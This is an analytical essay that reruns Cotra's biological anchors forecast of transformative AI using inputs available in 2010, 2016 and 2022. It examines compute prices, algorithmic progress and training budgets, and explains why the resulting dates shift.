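PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by his council of science and technology advisers, gives an example of algorithmic progress from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. The example is a production-planning problem solved by linear programming, which finds the best plan when costs and limits all rise in proportion to the quantities involved. Solving it with the computers and algorithms of 1988 would have taken 82 years. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

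Slides by Gurobi (2015), which makes optimisation software, describe what appears to be the test behind this example. The test, run on a Pentium 4 in November 2002, used a planning problem with about 1.6 million variables and 400,000 constraints. It compared versions of the program CPLEX going back to the first, from 1988. Running old and new software on the same machine separates the gain due to algorithms from the gain due to hardware.

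A factor of 43,000 in 15 years is 0.31 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed halves about once a year. The hardware factor of 1,000 is 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, the same as Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months. A forecaster who took the example as typical would therefore have expected algorithms to contribute about 50% more orders of magnitude than hardware.

But the linear programming speed-up was measured on one problem in one field. The council itself calls it "just one example" from numerical algorithms, in a sentence that brianpeiris's *Algorithms Rule Performance* leaves out and an answer on the discussion page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* includes. Linear programming also differs from AI in that the 1988 software could already solve the problem, given 82 years. In 2010 nobody had a program that would have become transformative AI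 if it had run for long enough, so there was no baseline for measuring a speed-up.

Cotra faced a milder version of this choice. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she noted that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, close to the 16 months for image recognition. She nevertheless assumed a halving every three years for transformative AI, which is less than half of either rate. Applying the same reduction to PCAST's example gives 0.11 to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 2.2 to 2.7 years.

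The 2010 run keeps Cotra's halving time of three years, or 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, as its central figure. This is slightly pessimistic by the discounted standard, which would bring the main date forward by two to five years. The figure is also a judgement Cotra made in 2020. Besides the image-recognition study, Cotra knew of only one paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and it came out in 2013, so a forecaster in 2010 had little evidence beyond Grötschel's example.

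### Which projects should set the budget?

Cotra's "willingness to spend" is hard to set for 2010 because nobody was trying to train anything like a transformative model. A forecaster would have had to choose a reference class of existing projects and use their spending as a guide.

The most literal choice is what researchers were paying to train neural networks and similar systems. In Epoch AI's data on 124 notable systems, the trend line starts in June 2009 at between 2 and 10 cents per training run, depending on the method, and roughly triples each year. By the end of 2010 it reaches between 12 and 46 cents. These figures cover only the compute for the final run, and they describe a typical notable system, whereas the model uses the cost of the most expensive one.

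There seems to be no record of what the most expensive neural-network run of 2010 cost. The central assumption here is $10,000, a guess at what a well-equipped laboratory could have spent. AWS let each customer run up to eight of the GPU machines without special permission, and eight cost about $12,000 a month. Moravec also gave $10,000 as the cost of an AI researcher's workstation in the mid-1980s.

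The budget then grows with the economy, at Cotra's 3 percent a year. The record available in 2010 gave little support for a faster rate, though 3 percent looks low now. Moravec had described thirty years in which AI researchers worked on cheaper and cheaper computers. The rise shown in Epoch AI's data had begun eighteen months earlier at most, and nobody had yet assembled the data.

A forecaster might instead have looked at what governments paid for large scientific computers. Nordhaus gives a list price of $50 million for an IBM supercomputer in 2002, so $100 million is a reasonable round figure for an ambitious project eight years later. Hemsoth (2010) reported in *GPU Supercomputing Arrives on Amazon's Cloud* that China's Tianhe-1A, which had just become the world's fastest computer, contained 7,168 of the same Tesla boards that Amazon was renting out. Renting that many from Amazon would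 have cost about $66 million a year. A $100 million training run would therefore have been equivalent to using all of Tianhe-1A's GPUs for a year and a half.

The supercomputing record doesn't point to fast-growing budgets either. The speed of the world's fastest machine rose from 59.7 billion FLOP per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. Nordhaus found that computing got cheaper at almost exactly the same rate in those years, so the rise could have happened without any growth in spending on the record machine.

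Each choice has an obvious weakness. Nobody was using supercomputers for AI on anything like this scale. Nordhaus repeats a National Research Council list of their important uses, which runs from defence and climate prediction to petroleum exploration and macroeconomics, and AI isn't on it. Moravec had argued that spending $20 million on one artificial person made no sense while human labour was so cheap. But the small budget, if it only grows with the economy, is still below $50,000 in the 2060s. The forecaster would have to believe that for half a century nobody would spend more than that to train a technology worth trillions of dollars, which was implausible even without knowing anything about the 2010s.

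### Running the model

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3e34 FLOP, and her best-guess run gives a probability a little below one half that about 2e35 FLOP is enough to train a transformative model. A round figure of 1e35 FLOP can represent the middle of her whole distribution, which assumes 2020 algorithms. If the compute needed halves every three years, it was about ten times as high in 2010, so the requirement with 2010 algorithms is about 1e36 FLOP.

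A developer with $10,000 could buy 1.1e19 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 16.9 orders of magnitude. The yearly growth is

0.201 (price) + 0.013 (budget) + 0.100 (algorithms) = 0.314

and 16.9 ÷ 0.314 is 54 years. The forecast is 2064.

With a budget of $100 million, the gap shrinks by four orders of magnitude to 12.9, and the wait falls to 41 years, giving a forecast of 2051. At these rates, each order of magnitude takes 3.2 years to close, so a budget ten thousand times larger brings the date forward by 13 years.

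| Budget in 2010 | Basis | FLOP it buys | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Typical notable system in Epoch AI's data | 3e14 | 2078 |
| $10,000 | Well-equipped laboratory | 1e19 | 2064 |
| $100 million | Large supercomputing project | 1e23 | 2051 |
| $160 billion | Cotra's ceiling, 1 percent of US GDP | 2e26 | 2041 |

The last row is an extreme case in which the developer immediately starts spending as much as Cotra thought anyone ever would. The wait is still 31 years, because not enough compute is available to buy.

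All four rows assume budgets that grow by 3 percent a year. If they grew as fast as Cotra's, a budget of $10,000 in 2010 would reach $10 million in 2015 and then double every two years, and the forecast would be about 2043. The assumption that budgets will stay small therefore delays the forecast more than the small starting budget does, and it was the natural assumption in 2010.

Applying Cotra's limit of 1e24 FLOP per dollar would move the $10,000 forecast from 2064 to 2081. If the price of compute halves every 18 months from 2010, it reaches that limit in 2055, when the developer is still three orders of magnitude short of the compute required. After that, only algorithms and economic growth can close the gap. The $100 million forecast stays at 2051 because that date comes before the limit is reached. The central run leaves the limit out because Cotra estimated it in 2020, and it isn't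 evidence of what a forecaster believed in 2010. Still, a forecast with a small, nearly flat budget depends on hardware improving for a very long time, so it is sensitive to when that improvement stops.

The same inputs give a date for each of Cotra's six anchors. The last column repeats the hand calculation with her own inputs.

| Anchor | 2010 inputs, $10,000 | 2010 inputs, $100 million | Cotra's inputs |
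|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2042 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Short-horizon network | 2051 | 2039 | 2035 |
| Genome | 2059 | 2046 | 2042 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2062 | 2050 | 2046 |
| Long-horizon network | 2074 | 2061 | 2061 |
| Evolution | 2083 | 2070 | 2074 |

With the supercomputing budget, every anchor gives a date within four years of the one it gives with Cotra's inputs. This matches the claim by the Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue that the model would have forecast around 2050 from a much earlier starting point, but the laboratory budget's forecast does not. The two forecasts are 41 and 54 years away, so neither fits the 30 years of Platt's law.

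The agreement is partly luck, because two differences nearly cancel. In the 2010 run, the supercomputing budget reaches only $156 million by 2025, about a sixth of the $1 billion that Cotra assumed. But the price of compute has fallen faster than she expected, so a dollar buys three times as much compute as in her model. The developer therefore starts the late 2020s with about half the compute in Cotra's model. From then on, the price falls faster than in her model, while the budget grows more slowly.

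### Faster and slower trends

The central run uses the middle of three price trends and the middle of three rates of algorithmic progress. In the table, the first date in each cell is for $10,000 and the second for $100 million.

| Price of compute | No algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every 3 years | PCAST's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 2108 / 2083 | 2074 / 2059 | 2050 / 2042 |
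| Halves every 18 months | 2085 / 2066 | 2064 / 2051 | 2046 / 2039 |
| Nordhaus's rate after 1980 | 2065 / 2051 | 2053 / 2043 | 2042 / 2035 |

Leaving out algorithmic progress follows the early forecasters, who extrapolated hardware alone. The right-hand column uses Grötschel's example to estimate algorithmic progress in AI. At the central price trend, switching between these two assumptions moves the date for the laboratory budget by almost forty years, three times as much as switching between the two budgets. A forecaster in 2010 had less evidence about algorithms than about anything else in the calculation except the requirement.

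Assuming faster algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward, but it also raises the compute requirement for 2010, which offsets part of the gain. The requirement of 1e35 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve at PCAST's rate, those of 2010 were more than a thousand times worse than those of 2020, which puts the 2010 requirement at 1e38 FLOP. Leaving it at 1e36 would give 2042 instead of 2046 in the middle row.

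Cotra's limits on how far the price of compute can fall and how much algorithms can improve rule out parts of the table. The price limit pushes every date in the left-hand column past 2100. In the middle column, it moves all three dates for $10,000 to 2081, because all three price trends reach the limit before then. For the supercomputing budget in that column, it adds two years at the fastest price trend and nothing at the others. The right-hand column avoids the price limit but exceeds the one on algorithms. A date of 2046 would require algorithms to improve by eight orders of magnitude after 2020, and Cotra allowed at most five for any anchor.

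### The largest training runs it predicts

This run of the model also predicts how much compute the largest training run will use in each year, which is easier to check than a date decades away. Algorithms don't affect this prediction because it counts the FLOP a developer buys. At the central price trend, a dollar buys 1.2e17 FLOP in 2020 and 1.2e18 in 2025. The budgets grow about a third by 2020 and a little over half by 2025.

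| Budget in 2010 | Largest run in 2020 | Largest run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.6e21 FLOP | 1.8e22 FLOP |
| $100 million | 1.6e25 FLOP | 1.8e26 FLOP |

The slower and faster price trends give a range of 5e20 to 9e21 for the laboratory budget in 2020, and 3e21 to 3e23 in 2025. Each figure is ten thousand times higher for the supercomputing budget. The two budgets' ranges don't overlap in either year, so even a rough measurement of the largest real training runs is enough to distinguish between them.

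### Where hindsight gets in

Of the inputs to the 2010 run, the compute requirement depends most on knowledge from after 2010. The run keeps Ajeya Cotra's estimate of it and replaces her inputs for prices, algorithms and spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the other three.

Several parts of that requirement depend on machines that didn't exist in 2010. To get from the brain's computation to a number of parameters, Cotra looked at the neural networks of 2020, including transformers, the design behind GPT-3. Typical designs performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and she assumed they would process inputs at a rate between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Together these ranges imply 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second,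 and she settled on about 30. A forecaster in 2010 could have done the same with the networks of the day, but had no particular reason to think that a transformative model would be a scaled-up version of one.

Cotra's weights on the anchors also draw on later evidence. She argued that training on short tasks could produce useful systems, partly because language models such as TabNine were already completing programmers' code in 2019 and 2020. Without such examples, a forecaster might have put less weight on the short-horizon anchor and more on the long-horizon one, whose date is 23 years later. For the lifetime anchor, by contrast, Cotra cut out amounts of compute that developers had already tried. If that cutoff were low enough to suit 2010, the median would be closer to her original 1e27 and the anchor's date about three years earlier.

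Even the price involves some hindsight, because counting single-precision FLOP on a rented GPU is the obvious choice for anyone who knows how people later trained neural networks. In 2010 these machines were specialised, and AWS warned customers that they would need specialised code to get the best performance. An ordinary laboratory might have achieved much less than a third of the peak speed. At a tenth, the date would be about a year and a half later.

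A forecaster in 2010 who wanted an estimate of the compute requirement from that period would more likely have used Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation roadmap or Moravec's figure for running a brain. Using either would have changed what the model was estimating as well as the size of the requirement.

The budget is harder to protect from hindsight than the other inputs, because it has no correct value to look up. Today $100 million seems a natural amount to spend on training an AI model, and it happens to give a date close to Cotra's. In 2010, justifying that budget would have required arguing that AI would soon move beyond the laboratory and compete with weather forecasting and weapons research for the world's largest computers. Somebody could have made that argument from the value of the technology alone, but nothing in the spending record supported it.

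## The model with inputs believable in 2016

By the autumn of 2016 a forecaster could base the training budget on real projects. In March DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In September Google described a neural network for translation that it was preparing for public use. Both had learned from enormous numbers of examples on dozens of GPUs, and enough is known about the hardware to make a rough estimate of what each cost. There was also new evidence on how quickly computing was getting cheaper and algorithms were improving. The 2016 run, like the 2010 one, is an original calculation that keeps Cotra's compute requirement and changes the other inputs.

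### A slower fall in the price of compute

At the end of September 2016 Amazon began renting out machines built around Nvidia's Tesla K80, a board that carries two GPUs. According to AWS (2016), the largest of these machines had 16 GPUs and a peak speed of 7e13 FLOP per second in single precision. AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016) gives the price as $14.40 an hour. With the usual assumption that training uses a third of the peak,

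7e13 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 3 ÷ $14.40 ≈ 5.8e15 FLOP per dollar

Feldman (2016) described the K80 machine as Amazon's first new one for this kind of work since the M2050 machine of 2010, so the two prices are fairly comparable. A dollar bought about five times as much compute on the K80 as it had on the M2050 just under six years earlier, a rate of tenfold every eight years or so. The 2010 run assumed that the price of compute would halve every 18 months, which implied a sixteenfold gain by the end of 2016, so hardware was already half an order of magnitude behind the forecast.

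Reserving the machine in advance lowered the price to $6.80 an hour, which doubled the computation per dollar. Supercomputers were in the same range. AI Impacts put the cost of the top ones at about $3 for each billion FLOP per second. If such a machine lasts three years and does useful work with a third of its capacity, that comes to 1e16 FLOP per dollar.

The trend in computing power per dollar matters more than its level. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four earlier collections of price data and found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. Growth since the 1940s had been slower, at tenfold every five years measured in instructions or every 7.7 years measured in FLOP.

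AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* looked only at recent hardware and found even slower improvement. It used two sets of data. In the first, which combined the launch prices and theoretical peak speeds of graphics chips, performance per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The second came from Passmark, a site that publishes benchmark scores and prices. AI Impacts retrieved old copies of Passmark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile, to avoid the very cheapest entries, which looked like errors. In this data, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12.

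| Trend | Time for a tenfold gain | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, previous 25 years | 4 years | 0.25 |
| Instructions per dollar since the 1940s | 5 years | 0.20 |
| FLOP per dollar since the 1940s | 7.7 years | 0.13 |
| Amazon's GPU rentals, 2010 to 2016 | 8.3 years | 0.12 |
| Passmark scores per dollar | 12 years | 0.08 |
| Peak GPU speed per dollar | 10–16 years | 0.06–0.10 |

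The 2016 run uses the Passmark figure of 12 years as its central price trend, which involves a little hindsight. The data extend into 2017, and Grace (2017) reported in November of that year that prices seemed to be falling substantially more slowly than before. But AI Impacts saw no sign that the rate had changed between 2011 and 2017, so a forecaster who searched the same archives in late 2016 should have found about the same trend. A forecaster who read only what was already published would have used a faster one.

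Even in 2016 there was reason to distrust the slow figure, because it counts only single-precision FLOP and chip makers were starting to sell chips that ran faster at lower precision. AI Impacts noticed that double-precision performance per dollar had got worse over five years, and guessed that makers were giving it up in favour of single precision. They could give up single precision for lower precision in the same way. As Feldman pointed out, Nvidia's newest board, the P100, ran twice as fast in half precision as in single, a feature meant for deep learning. Google had gone further with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip of its own design. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that a TPU working with 8-bit numbers translated a set of test sentences in 384 seconds, against 3,028 on a GPU. But those times are for running the finished system, which Google still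 trained in full precision.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* later found a tenfold gain in about eight years, close to the rate implied by Amazon's two rental prices, so the slow figure was probably too pessimistic.

### Algorithms in six fields

A forecaster in 2010 had little more evidence of algorithmic progress than one striking example from linear programming. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) provided broader evidence. Katja Grace collected records of progress in logic puzzles, board games, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning, and tried to separate the contribution of better programs from that of faster computers. She estimated that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware.

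The rate of improvement varied widely between fields. Programs for mixed integer programming, a relative of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed about every year (0.30 orders of magnitude a year). Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year (0.02 to 0.06 orders of magnitude). Chess and Go programs fell in between, with hardware and software each accounting for about half of the improvement.

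Grace warned that the fields people talk about may be the ones where progress happened to be fast. She trusted competitions more than surveys written afterwards because organisers choose the problems before anybody knows how well the programs will do. The satisfiability figures come from such competitions and show some of the slowest progress she found. Progress looked much faster when researchers chose satisfiability problems afterwards. Grötschel's example, which her study includes, was also chosen afterwards, so a careful reader in 2016 would have given it less weight than in 2010.

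Machine learning, the field that matters most here, was also the hardest to measure. Grace had accuracy scores for speech recognition, parsing and vision, and in many areas the gains were shrinking. But accuracy scores don't show how much compute a given level of performance takes, and she pointed out that a percentage point gained near the top may be worth far more than one gained near the bottom. AlexNet was the large recent exception to the shrinking gains. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network AlexNet used, recalled that it reached 15 percent error when everyone else was at 25 percent. He credited an old method, an extremely efficient GPU implementation, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. The contributions of hardware, data and algorithms are hard to separate in that account.

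The central run keeps Cotra's rate, at which the compute needed halves every three years, or falls by 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. Grace's lower figure gives the same rate if hardware improves by 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, as it did for most of the period she studied. If algorithmic progress slows along with hardware progress, perhaps because researchers need faster computers to find better methods, her range would mean only 0.04 to 0.08 orders of magnitude a year.

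### What AlphaGo and Google's translator cost

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) has an appendix estimating the compute used in well-known training runs. For Google's translation system, it calculates 2e20 FLOP from nine days of training on 96 K80 boards at a third of their peak speed. Renting those boards from Amazon for nine days would have cost about $37,000.

But that figure is for the version trained on a public research dataset. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and arrived at 6.8e21 FLOP. At Amazon's price, that would cost $1.2 million, with a range of $370,000 to $3.7 million.

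AlphaGo was cheaper. Its three networks took 50 GPUs a little over four weeks to train, which at 90 cents per GPU-hour is about $31,000. DeepMind also had to generate 30 million positions by having the program play itself. On the generous assumptions that each position took 20,000 moves of play and that one GPU managed 720 moves a second, this adds about $210,000, for a total of about $240,000.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at Amazon's 2016 price |
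|---|---|---|
| Google's translator, research version | 2e20 | $37,000 |
| Xception (image recognition) | 4e20 | $78,000 |
| AlphaGo, including self-play | – | $30,000–$240,000 |
| Neural Architecture Search (designing networks automatically) | 2e21–3e21 | $330,000–$460,000 |
| Google's translator, production version | 6.8e21 | $1.2 million |

A budget of $1 million is therefore a reasonable starting value, a hundred times what the laboratory in the 2010 run would have been spending by 2016. It is uncertain by a factor of about three in each direction, because the estimate for the largest run on the list depends on OpenAI's guess about a dataset that Google had not published.

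An error in the price level mostly cancels out. The budget is a known amount of compute multiplied by a price, and the model then divides by the same price to get the compute that budget buys. If Google's own computers cost a tenth of what Amazon charged, the translator cost $120,000, but that sum would still have bought 6.8e21 FLOP. Such an error does make the dollar figures hard to compare across years. Cotra also put AlphaStar at about $1 million, although it used some fifteen times as much compute as the translator.

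As in 2010, the budget grows by 3 percent a year with the economy.

### The result

The middle of Cotra's distribution is about 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With those of 2016, four years less advanced, it is 2.5e35. A developer with $1 million could buy 5.8e21, which leaves a gap of 13.6 orders of magnitude. The yearly growth is

0.083 (price) + 0.013 (budget) + 0.100 (algorithms) = 0.196

and 13.6 ÷ 0.196 is 69 years. The forecast is 2085.

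Taken separately, the anchors give dates ranging from 2050 for the lifetime anchor to 2116 for the evolution anchor, with 2065 for the short-horizon network and 2083 for the medium-horizon network. Only the lifetime anchor, which needs the least compute, gives a date as early as Cotra's overall forecast.

The date also depends on a very long run of algorithmic progress, 6.5 orders of magnitude after 2020. With Cotra's limit of five, algorithms stop improving around 2070, leaving only cheaper hardware and economic growth as sources of progress, and the forecast becomes 2102.

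### Why more evidence made the forecast later

The 2010 run with a laboratory's budget gave 2064, so six more years of evidence delayed the forecast date by 21 years. Under Platt's law, the delay would have been only six years.

The 2010 forecaster would have expected the laboratory to be spending about $12,000 by 2016. The real figure was about $1 million, which closes nearly two orders of magnitude of the gap and, at the growth rate assumed in 2010, makes the forecast six years earlier. The price of a GPU in 2016 was worse than expected, which delays it by a year and a half. With only these two changes, the new forecast would have been 2059.

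The other 26 years come from the slower price trend. In 2010 the forecaster expected hardware to contribute 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, but in 2016 expects only 0.083. Total growth from all three sources falls from 0.31 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude takes five years instead of three. That slowdown applies to all of the more than thirteen orders of magnitude remaining, whereas a larger budget reduces the number remaining only once.

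The forecast also moves later with a supercomputer's budget of $100 million, from 2051 to 2075. With the price trends already published, the direction of the change depends on which one the forecaster picked. The gain in FLOP per dollar since the 1940s would have given 2072, still later than the 2010 forecast of 2064. The two faster trends would have given earlier dates. Instructions per dollar since the 1940s, with a tenfold gain every five years, would have given about 2060, and the trend of the previous 25 years, with a tenfold gain every four, would have given 2054.

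### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The last column replaces the $1 million with $200 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP, which is Cotra's ceiling.

| Input changed | Date with $1 million | Date with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (central run) | 2085 | 2058 |
| Price: tenfold gain in 16 years | 2094 | 2063 |
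| Price: tenfold gain in 10 years | 2080 | 2055 |
| Price: tenfold gain in 7.7 years | 2072 | 2050 |
| Price: tenfold gain in 4 years | 2054 | 2039 |
| Algorithms: half as fast as hardware | 2113 | 2075 |
| Algorithms: as fast as hardware | 2092 | 2062 |
| Algorithms: compute needed halves every year | 2052 | 2039 |

The two rows above the last apply Grace's two estimates to the slower price trend. The last row uses the rate from mixed integer programming and would need algorithms to improve far beyond Cotra's limit.

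The right-hand column also applies to a budget that starts at $1 million and rises steeply, because once spending reaches 1 percent of GDP, its earlier path doesn't affect the date. Even if budgets doubled only every two years, the rate Cotra assumed after 2025, spending would reach that ceiling in the mid-2050s and the central forecast would be 2058. A forecaster in 2016 who foresaw the full rise in budgets but believed the slow price trend would still have given a later date than Cotra's.

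Combining a large budget with the long-run trend in FLOP per dollar gives exactly 2050. This result is not very impressive, because the trend, a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, is close to the rate Cotra used, and the ceiling, the requirement and the pace of algorithmic progress are also hers.

The forecast for the largest training run is easier to test. The central inputs give 1.4e22 FLOP in 2020 and 4.3e22 in 2025. Across the price trends in the table, the range is 1.2e22 to 6.6e22 in 2020 and 2.8e22 to 1.4e24 in 2025. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go entirely by playing itself. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. That is eleven times the central forecast for 2020 and almost four times the one for 2025.

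### Could a forecaster have seen the budgets coming?

*AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose by a factor of 300,000 from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI published this analysis in May 2018. Most of the runs it is based on were public by the end of 2016, but nobody had put them on one graph.

The slope of that graph would have depended on when somebody drew it. The appendix puts AlexNet at 5e17 FLOP. The largest run it works through by the end of 2015 is Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recognition system that used about fifty times as much compute, which implies a doubling time of a little under seven months. Google's production translator, from September 2016, used more than 13,000 times as much as AlexNet, which shortens the doubling time to three and a half months. Counting only the research version,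 which leaves out OpenAI's guess about the production data, gives five and a half months.

Part of that growth came from cheaper hardware. After adjusting for the fall in Amazon's rental prices, spending grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year up to the end of 2015, or about 8 a year if the translator is included. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, later measured a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 onwards. The 2.5 figure comes from only two training runs, so the close agreement is partly luck, but a forecaster in early 2016 could have calculated it in a week with a spreadsheet.

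That forecaster would have had good reasons to doubt it. When OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it found that the compute used by learning systems had doubled about every two years until 2012. This roughly matches Moore's law, so rising budgets can explain little of the growth. The trend also held through booms and slumps in AI funding. Three or four unusual years were not obviously enough evidence that this fifty-year trend had ended.

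Between 2014 and 2016, researchers usually used more GPUs by giving each one a different share of the data, and the returns diminished as they added more. OpenAI says that this also limited the value of larger runs. New techniques, such as training on much larger batches of examples and searching automatically through many network designs, later raised the limit. Someone who knew the field well in 2015 might have had more reason than an outsider to expect spending to level off.

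The commercial evidence pointed the other way. AIwire reported that customers had wondered why Amazon took two years to offer the K80, and suggested that scientific computing alone had been too small a market to justify it. Demand from machine learning, databases and video had changed that. An analyst it quoted expected AI and deep learning to be major areas of growth over the next few years, mostly on rented computers. Nordhaus's list of supercomputer uses had not included AI, but by 2016 Amazon listed it first among the uses of its new machine. This was evidence that more people would pay for training, but it gave little indication of how much any one of them would pay for a single run.

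So the rise was visible only to someone who compiled the data and trusted a short trend over a long one, though trusting the short trend too much leads to a different mistake.

Two months after OpenAI's analysis appeared, Carey pointed out that if compute grows tenfold every year and its price falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment must rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about $20 billion a year, and the cost of a single experiment would match that budget in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for five or six years if it spent 1 percent of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add three or four years. Carey concluded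 that the trend could last for 3.5 to 10 years at most.

Carey treated these as upper limits and said the trend might stop sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. By Carey's figures, no private company could afford to sustain it that long.

Carey also compared the trend with the brain. The estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain had a median of 1e18 FLOP per second, a thousand times Cotra's figure, so simulating eighteen years of childhood would take about 6e26 FLOP. If the trend continued, developers would reach that within 3.5 years. He was unsure whether it would be enough, and thought AI might well need more training than a child because it learned more slowly. His calculation resembles Cotra's lifetime anchor, which is where rapid budget growth makes the most difference.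 In the 2016 run, that anchor's date is 2050 if budgets grow with the economy and 2027 if they grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. The faster growth moves the date for the middle of the distribution only to 2058, because budgets reach the ceiling around 2030, when most of the gap remains.

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, calculated how long the naive extrapolation could continue. If the compute for the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months and prices stayed the same, the cost of training one would pass US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, this would happen in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Chips would run short earlier, because by the end of 2025 training one model would take every GPU in every data centre for three years. June 2026 has passed, and no training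 run has cost anything close to US GDP.

CSET already saw signs of a slowdown when it made the calculation. GPT-3 had used less compute than the trend predicted, and even a planned model with a trillion parameters would have been a year behind the trend. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* dated the slowdown earlier, to about the time OpenAI published its analysis. It found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten doublings under the old trend.

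A forecaster in 2016 could have chosen among three budget paths, each with some support in the record. Under the central price trend, they give very different predictions for the largest run.

| Growth of a $1 million budget after 2016 | Largest run in 2020 | Largest run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year, with the economy | 1.4e22 FLOP | 4.3e22 FLOP |
| 2.5 times a year, as from 2012 to 2015 | 4.9e23 FLOP | 1.3e26 FLOP |
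| 8 times a year until it reaches 1 percent of GDP | 5e25 FLOP | 9e27 FLOP |

By 2025, the first and last rows differ by more than five orders of magnitude. Switching from the slowest price trend that AI Impacts found to the fastest changes the 2025 figure by less than two orders of magnitude.

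## The 2022 rerun with superforecasters' inputs

By 2022, forecasters of AI budgets had more to extrapolate from than a handful of runs on rented GPUs. GPT-3 was two years old that summer, and Cotra's draft had been circulating for almost as long. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, was then running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included questions about compute prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress. FRI and Rose Hadshar later put the answers into Cotra's model and published the result in July 2023 as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

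The 2022 rerun is the closest of the published reruns to a hindcast. Like the 2010 and 2016 runs, it keeps Cotra's compute requirement. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090.

### Who made the forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on threats to humanity's survival and 80 were superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) defines superforecasters as experienced forecasters who had proved accurate on shorter-run questions in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

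Only 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered each of the three questions the rerun needed. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each one, but only five or six of them specialised in AI, so the main analysis relies on the superforecasters. The superforecasters built their record mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

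### From questions to inputs

None of the tournament's questions asked for exactly what Cotra's model needs. The budget question was how much somebody would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. FRI and Hadshar used the median answer for 2024 as the starting budget, although Cotra's figure is for 2025. They inferred the growth rate from the medians for 2024 and 2050. If a forecast rises from A to B in 26 years, then

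doubling time = 26 × log 2 ÷ log(B ÷ A)

The budget started at $35 million and doubled every 8.4 years, or grew 8.6 percent a year. This implies that the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050.

For price, participants forecast the dollars per billion FLOP per second of the cheapest widely used processor, and the conversion worked the same way. For algorithms, they forecast how much less compute than AlexNet a network would need to match its accuracy at recognising images. That question covered only 2024 and 2030, so the rerun infers a rate from those six years and extends it to 2100.

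| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
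| Compute needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

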